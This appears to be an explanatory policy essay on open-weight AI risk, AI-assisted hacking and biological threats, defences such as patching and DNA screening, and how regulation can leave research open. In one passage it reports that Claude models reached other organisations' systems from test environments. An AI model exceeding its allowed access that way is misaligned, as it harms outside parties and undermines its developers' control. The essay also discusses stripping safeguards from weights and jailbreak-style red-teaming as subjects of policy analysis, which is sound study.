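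*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the release of powerful open-weight models. It recommends that developers compare a new model with existing tools and closed models. It also recommends testing the most dangerous version that a well-equipped attacker could make from the weights, by removing the safeguards and training the model further. These tests are demanding, even though some of the paper's authors work for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and has an interest in publishing them.

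In a hypothetical trial, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. 5% succeed with a search engine, 12% with the best existing open-weight model, and 15% with a new model stripped of its safeguards. The new model's marginal risk is the 3-percentage-point difference between the two models, because criminals can already download the older one. Detecting a difference that small takes about 2,000 people in each group, so a small trial that finds "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety.

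The choice of comparison can make almost any release look harmless. If each model is compared only with the one before it, five models in a row could each add 3 percentage points and raise the success rate from 12% to 27% without any single release causing alarm. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend, and a comparison with the search engine in every trial would show it. Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one can also mislead, because the closed model's owner can still block requests and ban users. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

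### What bans and export controls could do

A country that banned the publication of dangerous model weights could enforce the ban against its own developers and websites, but it couldn't delete copies that people already had or stop publication abroad. The leading open-weight models in the 2026 hacking tests came from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so a US ban on publication would not have stopped their release. A ban on using foreign weights could make matters worse, because hospitals would obey it and criminal gangs would not. In Commey's model, a ban on use would lower λ_D and leave λ_S unchanged.

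The international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on AI models with expert-level virology skills is more promising because it is narrow. Only a few companies can train leading models today, so an agreement between a few governments would cover most of those companies. More governments will need to join as training gets cheaper.

Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to restore dangerous abilities far better than models given safeguards only after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering can't stop users from supplying the missing information. It will probably also work less well for hacking than for virology, since finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it well.

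Export controls on chips can slow a foreign developer's next model but, as Commey points out, can't stop the developer from publishing a model it has already trained. The controls may also limit how many copies of a very large model someone can run, which matters if an attack needs thousands of agents. The United States loosened its controls somewhat in January 2026, when it began case-by-case review of some sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would refuse these sales.

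The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some developers delay publication even though no law requires it. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Encouraging more developers to do this seems more achievable than a general ban, although a company in a hurry can skip the delay.

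### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should come before nonproliferation. Nonproliferation requires every capable developer to comply, and one that doesn't can undo the efforts of the rest. If nonproliferation succeeds, it leaves a few companies in control of the technology, so a single theft or bad decision can affect everyone. It also leaves fewer people able to study the models and build defences.

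Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the context needed to detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can check the sender and the link. They therefore want most defences to be at the point of attack. Such defences, which include the British refund rules for fraud victims, still work when the attacker uses an open-weight model or no AI at all.

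Governments seem to be moving towards this view on hacking. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Lawfare takes this to mean that the alliance no longer believes it can limit offensive hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

AI may still advance faster than society can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. But attackers may adopt it sooner than their targets, since criminals don't have to go through a procurement process as a hospital does. Toner admits that she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI. A new technique could also suddenly make models that are already public much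 more dangerous, leaving society no time to adapt.

Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to defend against. A hospital has to protect every computer it owns, because a hacker needs only one way in. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Security fixes can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defending against biological attacks may be harder still, because nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight the way companies can distribute a software fix.

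The last objection is that a company can never withdraw a model once it has published it. When the evidence is unclear, this is a good reason to wait, since the company can still publish later. But waiting protects people only while no equivalent model is available, and defenders lose useful tools in the meantime. For hacking, where comparable open-weight models follow within months, a short delay for specific repairs makes more sense than an indefinite one. Longer restrictions are easier to justify for models that could help someone cause a pandemic, because vaccines and stockpiles can take years to prepare and far fewer honest users need those capabilities.

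## How can the targets of AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks be protected?

Some attackers will get capable models whatever governments and AI companies do, so their targets need protection that works no matter which model the attacker has. Most of the useful measures against hacking are old ones that many organisations never fully adopted. Companies that make DNA to order carry out one of the main checks against biological attacks, but it is largely voluntary.

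### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that a dangerous capability has already spread and describe three ways to reduce the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

In their example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some of these emails by keeping its employees' contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to spot phishing and by letting very few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers make the stolen ones less useful. Punishing the criminal counts as avoidance, even though it happens after the attack, because its main purpose is to deter.

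Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a brainstorming aid and don't vouch for the measures they list. They apply it to cyberterrorism but not to biology, though it is easy to extend to biology.

| | Ransomware attack on a hospital | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecute gangs; take systems off the public internet | Screen DNA orders and the people who place them |
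| Defend | Install updates; limit what each account can do | Detect outbreaks early; vaccinate; ventilate buildings |
| Remedy | Restore from offline backups; send patients elsewhere | Treat the sick; keep essential services running |

Which row a measure belongs in depends on what counts as the first harm. A vaccine given after the first infections is a defence if the first harm is an epidemic, but a remedy if it is the release of the pathogen. This matters little in practice, since the table is mainly useful for finding empty cells, where a type of protection is missing. For example, a hospital with good defences but no backups can't restore its data when those defences fail.

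### Attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run hacking tools largely by itself. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security tests. They are cheap and fast and search exhaustively, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter.

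Companies in Japan reported fewer than 200 breaches a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. The figures leave out financial and telecoms companies, but they can also count one attack many times, because many customers of an attacked cloud provider may each file a report. According to Nippon.com, AI tools probably helped the attackers in many of these cases, but the regulator's figures don't show how many.

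The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that similar campaigns have targeted government and police, among others, since at least October. The title says "Super Intelligence" because of a Trump administration order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets.

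These agencies agree on the timing, which makes a real increase likely. None of them can say how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

The FBI's notice focuses on ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but a search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but removing the tool from GitHub didn't stop people from getting it.

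### From a flaw to an installed update

A software flaw can endanger a hospital until someone finds and reports it, the software maker writes and tests a fix, and the hospital installs that fix. AI has sped up the early steps most. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws.

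Faster fixes don't help a hospital much if it installs them slowly. Suppose AI cuts the time a software maker takes to fix a flaw from 100 days to 10, but a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix. If attackers can turn the fix into a working attack within a day, as GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest, the hospital is exposed to that attack for 29 days however quickly the fix was made, and only faster installation shortens this period.

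More repairs also mean more work. The Record reported that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. If a hospital's staff can test and install 40 updates a month and 60 arrive each month, they will be 240 behind after a year and will have to choose which flaws to leave open. The FBI recommends starting with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, rather than ranking all flaws by general severity. That is sound advice, but to follow it the hospital needs to know how its systems connect, and many organisations don't know this about their own.

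Hospitals can be slow to install security updates because a scanner may run on an old operating system that the hospital can't update without the manufacturer's approval, and because staff can't restart a ward's computers whenever they like. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, yet it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Schools and small public agencies often have even fewer technical staff, perhaps only one person.

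Such organisations will find the NCSC's latest advice very hard to follow. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install updates within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Putting fewer systems on the internet is more realistic for a small hospital, and a system that nobody can reach from outside is less urgent to update.

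AI can also help defenders respond, but the NCSC's David Chismon expects it to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. The FBI still wants defenders to automate the most urgent steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines, and have people review them afterwards. A shop can accept a few false alarms in exchange for that speed, but a hospital would have to exempt the systems that patients depend on, which are the ones ransomware gangs most want to reach.

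### Old methods and a new tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September, they invited a second engineer to fake job interviews and persuaded him to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. The file contained malware that the computer's security software didn't catch.

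On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool to break into the machines of two colleagues, including the engineer they had targeted in June. One of those machines held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used the credential to run a malicious script, and within about four minutes they had received the money from Binance's online wallets.

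Most of this attack would have been possible ten years ago. Fake job interviews are a well-known hacking technique, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI was new. His description seems right, but it doesn't show that the theft would have failed without the tool. Attackers who control one engineer's computer have other ways to reach the next, and Binance has an obvious interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated.

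The defences that might have stopped the attack are also mostly ordinary. Binance could have prevented engineers from running unknown software on work computers, used credentials that expire quickly, and delayed unusually large transfers. The AI tool's access also needs to be restricted, as an employee's would be if it were too broad. The FBI recommends requiring a person's approval before an internal AI tool that reads untrusted material, such as emails, can make payments or change records.

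Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Few victims have such a remedy. A hospital, for example, can't make its patients' leaked medical records private again.

### Grants, disclosure, liability and shared teams

The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. Public money makes most sense for organisations that can't raise prices to pay for security. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission set aside $200 million for a three-year trial of cybersecurity funding for schools and libraries, and applicants asked for $3.7 billion. This suggests that many schools would buy more protection if they could afford it, although the total doesn't measure need, because applicants had every reason to ask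 for a lot. Equipment bought with a grant also needs someone to run it after the grant ends.

Requiring companies to disclose breaches and flaws costs less. Japan requires companies to report breaches within three to five days of discovering them, which is why its regulator could publish the October figures so soon. Since September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. An early warning can help other users before a fix exists. But the reports also give the authorities a collection of unrepaired flaws that spies would want to steal, so they need very good protection.

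Liability would give software makers a stronger reason to prevent flaws, much as refund rules did for British banks. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if defective software injures them or destroys their personal data, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates. But only individuals can claim. A patient hurt in a ransomware attack on a hospital might have a case, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of a month without its computers. The directive also would not have helped much with WannaCry, because a fix already existed.

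Shared response teams suit small organisations because serious attacks on any one of them are rare. If each of 100 schools suffers a serious attack every ten years, a joint team will handle about ten a year, whereas a school with its own team would be paying for staff it rarely needed. Sharing works less well if AI lets criminals attack many schools at once. A team sized for ten incidents a year could not cope with a month like Japan's October, so it would need agreements to borrow staff from elsewhere.

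Such teams are also hard to fund. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that preparation benefits many organisations while a few bear the cost, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. In September 2025 the US government stopped funding a centre that shares threat warnings and helps state and local governments respond to attacks, and the centre began charging for membership. The smallest towns need it most and are probably the most likely to drop out. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for specified emergencies. The register could show when several agencies are counting on the same team, but nobody has tried it.

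### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

AI companies and government testers now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but those test results are only weak evidence that the models would provide such help.

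The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

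AI models help novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as people without them. The difference is probably because laboratory work depends so much on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. Both trials used models that are now well behind the frontier, so they are better evidence of what held novices back in 2025 than of what the newest models can do.

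### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker trying to build a pathogen might have to do the same. A careful supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether the order is a concern, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and tell the authorities.

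The main voluntary screening scheme, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, says its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Its rules don't bind the remaining suppliers, and an attacker needs only one of them. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut rivals that screen. Even a careful supplier can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Customers who make DNA on machines in their own laboratories avoid screening unless it is built into the machines.

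Tests of screening have been few and discouraging. In an FBI-approved exercise, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of a historical pandemic virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic code no longer resembles the listed one. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested screening programs on thousands of such designs and found that some programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have worked.

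By early 2026 neither the United States, the UK nor the EU had a law in force that required every supplier to screen. The US relied on a 2024 framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require the suppliers themselves to screen. The UK had published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make suppliers check both orders and customers. Compulsory screening looks well worthwhile, because it would remove the advantage companies gain by skipping it and would burden honest customers only slightly.

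Screening can't stop someone who already has a pathogen, such as an insider at a laboratory, so countries also need defences against outbreaks. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and vaccine funders have since set a target of 100 days. Early detection and better ventilation would help until a vaccine is ready, and would also protect people from natural outbreaks.

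### Who pays, and how to find out what works

These measures place few limits on AI research because they apply to hospitals, software makers and DNA suppliers. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. The measures will still affect some researchers. Biologists may wait longer for DNA, and security testers lose a useful tool when a website removes something like ARTEX. The EU's liability rules spare volunteers by exempting open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

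Potential victims and taxpayers bear most of the cost of protection. DNA suppliers can pass the cost of screening on to their customers, but a public hospital has to pay for security from the same budget as nurses. AI companies pay little, even when their products add to the danger. A levy on them would be fairer, but it would be hard to collect from a foreign developer whose open-weight model a gang has downloaded.

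Nobody has evaluated these measures as thoroughly as Frontier Economics evaluated Britain's refund rules. Deliberate pandemics are too rare to provide data, so governments will have to rely on exercises and more test orders like the MIT team's. School cybersecurity is much easier to study. When schools ask for 18 times the money available, governments could share it fairly by holding a lottery among similar applicants, then compare the winners with the losers to see whether the money prevents breaches.

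## How can rules against misuse leave AI research open?

Rules aimed at AI itself can restrict research more than backups or DNA screening do. For example, a law against stealing patient records leaves a university free to study how AI models find software flaws, but requiring a licence to train a capable model might restrict that research, even if the university has never harmed anyone.

### Four research freedoms

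People use "open" to describe several freedoms in AI research, and a rule can restrict one without restricting the others. For example, a university researcher who studies how AI finds flaws in hospital software may want to train and examine models, publish her findings, share the weights of a model she has built, and test other people's models and software.

| Type of rule | Studying models | Publishing findings | Sharing weights | Testing other people's systems |
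|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws against fraud and hacking | Free | Free | Free | Needs the owner's permission |
| Safety reports from the largest developers | Free | Free | Free, after a report | Free if already lawful |
| Licences to train capable models | Restricted | Free | Depends on the licence | Free if already lawful |
| Bans on publishing weights | Free, but with fewer models to study | Mostly free | Banned | Harder, because testers depend on the company for access |
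| Limits on dangerous findings | Free | Restricted | Sometimes restricted | Free, but testers can't always share the results |

Laws against harmful use leave the most freedom overall, but they can put security testers at legal risk. An honest tester and a thief may send the same commands to a hospital's server, and the main difference under computer-crime laws is whether the owner gave permission.

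In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development, which is a reason to concentrate on use. That fits fraud well, but recent accidents show its limits. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from its test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No customer was involved, so a rule about customers would not have helped. Developers probably need some rules on how they run tests, but such rules can leave them free to choose what to study, much as a biology laboratory has to contain its pathogens but can still experiment on them.

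### What makes an intervention extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features of extraordinary interventions. They respond to expected harm before anyone has shown that the harm is real. They restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. They bypass ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

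Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for an intervention the more of the three marks it has. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but less so when a milder measure would work. They also worry that restrictions would keep growing, because a government determined to contain AI might move from licensing models to restricting open weights and even researchers' movements.

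The marks are useful, but not equally so. Building codes apply before a fire and burden builders who have never caused one. Compulsory DNA screening, the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor support, would apply before an attack and burden innocent suppliers. Much ordinary safety law has the first two marks, so the third seems the best warning sign. A legislature can also pass a bad law, but researchers can at least read the bill and object to it.

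### Six rules compared

| Rule | Acts before harm is shown? | Burdens people who did not cause it? | Bypasses ordinary lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department guidance | No | Slightly, through pressure to keep records | No, it applies existing law |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes, with their agreement | Yes, but it is not binding |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with research exemptions | No |
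| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, mainly the largest developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, mainly the largest developers | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Yes | No |

The guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) issued on 3 December comes closest to regulating only the use of AI. It tells prosecutors how to judge the precautions of a company under investigation. Under the guidance, using AI does not change what counts as a crime, and unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company guilty. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal duties.

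The memo could still affect research indirectly. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that prosecutors should ask whether a company acted reasonably in using an AI service that stores no prompts or answers. A medical research firm might choose such a service to protect patients. Its lawyers may now advise it to keep more records, although the memo doesn't require any particular method.

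The White House accord of September 2026 applies earlier, while companies train and release frontier models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. It places no burden on universities, but it does little for outside researchers, since the auditors report to the company's board and the public may never see what they find.

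The EU's AI Act, which is binding, exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that builds a model for a paper and later licenses it to a hospital could lose this exemption because of the word "solely". The Act also exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Developers who publish a general-purpose model and its weights under a free licence are excused from most of the technical documentation, but they still have to summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

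California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a safety plan, and a report when they release a new model. Serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers don't need the state's approval to release a model.

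These thresholds exclude most university work. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take about nine and a half months to reach the EU's threshold and almost eight years to reach California's. But like the spending limits discussed earlier, the thresholds will miss more of the dangerous models as training takes less computation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts universities doing academic research. The legislature first passed a version that would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Dropping it was better for open research, but left the state with less power to act if a company's own report describes a serious danger.

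The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would keep a power to block models but make it hard to use. According to The Next Web, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part. The court hearing is a good safeguard because a judge can demand evidence and an official can't block a model on suspicion alone. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" is more of a problem, because the developer may already have published the weights by the time officials can prove it.

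SB 53 is probably the best of these approaches for research, because it requires only a few large companies to provide information and doesn't require anyone to get permission. It is too early to say whether the law reduces misuse.

### Protection for people who test AI

Outside researchers find faults that AI companies miss or would rather not publicise, but they can get into trouble for it. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into writing a phishing email to show that its safeguards are weak has usually broken the company's terms. She may lose her account, and may fear a lawsuit.

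Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and to protect those testers' accounts from bans (a technical safe harbour). Since a company can't easily tell a tester from a criminal, an independent body such as a university could vet testers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a ban. Longpre and colleagues wanted the protection to cover critics as well as testers the company had chosen.

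The United States still has no general law of this kind. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who is testing whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants. In 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to let researchers bypass technical locks to study such faults in AI. It thought that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans, didn't come from the law against bypassing those locks. Its reasoning supports the case for technical safe harbours. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on safe harbours, though they point out that people on both sides of the wider debate support them.

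Europe's written commitments go further. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions. The companies also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary, and it mainly protects evaluators the company has given access to.

A criminal might try to use a safe harbour as an excuse, so the law can make protection depend on conduct, such as reporting the flaw promptly and taking no more data than necessary to prove it. Someone who copies a hospital's records and demands money would still be guilty. Such a law would have few drawbacks, and it would correct the main way rules on use restrict research.

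### Publishing a flaw in encryption

The freedom to publish is the hardest to protect, because attackers can learn from the same paper that alerts defenders. Anthropic's recent work on cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data private and prove who sent it, includes cases with very different risks.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's Mythos model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Key strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. Because HAWK was not yet protecting anyone's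 data, publication put nobody at risk, and it helped keep a weak method out of future standards. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

Anthropic was more careful with its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption standards. It showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group that included some of those cryptographers, concluded that the new attack was far from practical and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Because cryptographers had two weeks to review the results privately, the public got a reliable explanation along with the alarming result.

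On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in encryption that people already use. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding the methods. They say there is no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

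Withholding the methods seems right for now, because organisations need time to replace the old encryption. But it stops outside experts from checking the claims or finding out whether related systems share the weakness. And replacing the encryption won't protect data that spies have already copied, since they can keep it until they learn to decrypt it. A date for publishing the details, or for an independent review of whether to publish, would make the secrecy easier to accept.

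### The reported request to pause research

Keeping a finding secret for a while is different from not looking for it. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear was that China could steal the work. The NSA has since pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

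If the reports are right, the request had all three marks: nobody had shown that an attacker was using the weaknesses, the burden fell on the researchers who found them, and no legislature had approved it. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the NSA's vetting to a secret regulatory regime, but considers the government's approach smart and proactive. A short pause may well be sensible when a finding could endanger banks and hospitals. The secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether a pause has gone on too long or spread to unrelated research.

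The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts delays in disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people come to trust encryption when it survives open attempts to break it, and that discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is strongest for systems that few people use yet, such as HAWK. It is weaker against the fear that discoveries will be stolen, since a discovery can't be stolen before it is made. But tighter security would reduce that risk without leaving weaknesses in encryption for a rival to find first.

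Companies can restrict research without a government asking them to. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Use of Claude To Research Vulnerabilities In Widely Used Encryption* (2026) reports that even verified security researchers can no longer use Anthropic's latest models for this work. The ban also covers the post-quantum replacements for that encryption. Including them looks like a mistake, because the best time for outsiders to find a flaw in a new standard is before everyone has adopted it.

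### What happened to the encryption controls

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a dangerous technology. It restricted exports, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code for an encryption method on T-shirts to show how hard it was to separate a forbidden product from speech. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back most of the controls, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

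The controls also did lasting damage. To comply, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad, some of it with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days. Many websites kept supporting the weakened encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick browsers into using it.

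This is a good precedent against restricting tools that protect many honest users. It is less relevant to the December findings, because encryption software mainly protects people, while a method for breaking it mainly helps attackers until a replacement is in place. A closer precedent is a 1981 arrangement under which American cryptographers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication. The decision came at publication, and researchers remained free to continue their work, which is roughly what Goldwasser recommends now.

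### When punishment comes too late

The main objection to regulating use is that punishment requires a culprit and comes after the harm. It can't undo a pandemic, and it may not deter criminals who expect to escape it. If a gang expects to steal $1 million and has a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $50 million to outweigh the gain. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members may face no penalty at all.

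Laws on use can apply before any harm is done, because prosecutors can charge people with attempting or planning a crime, and can charge those who knowingly help. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have banned any description of bomb-making on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions, so chemistry lessons remained legal.

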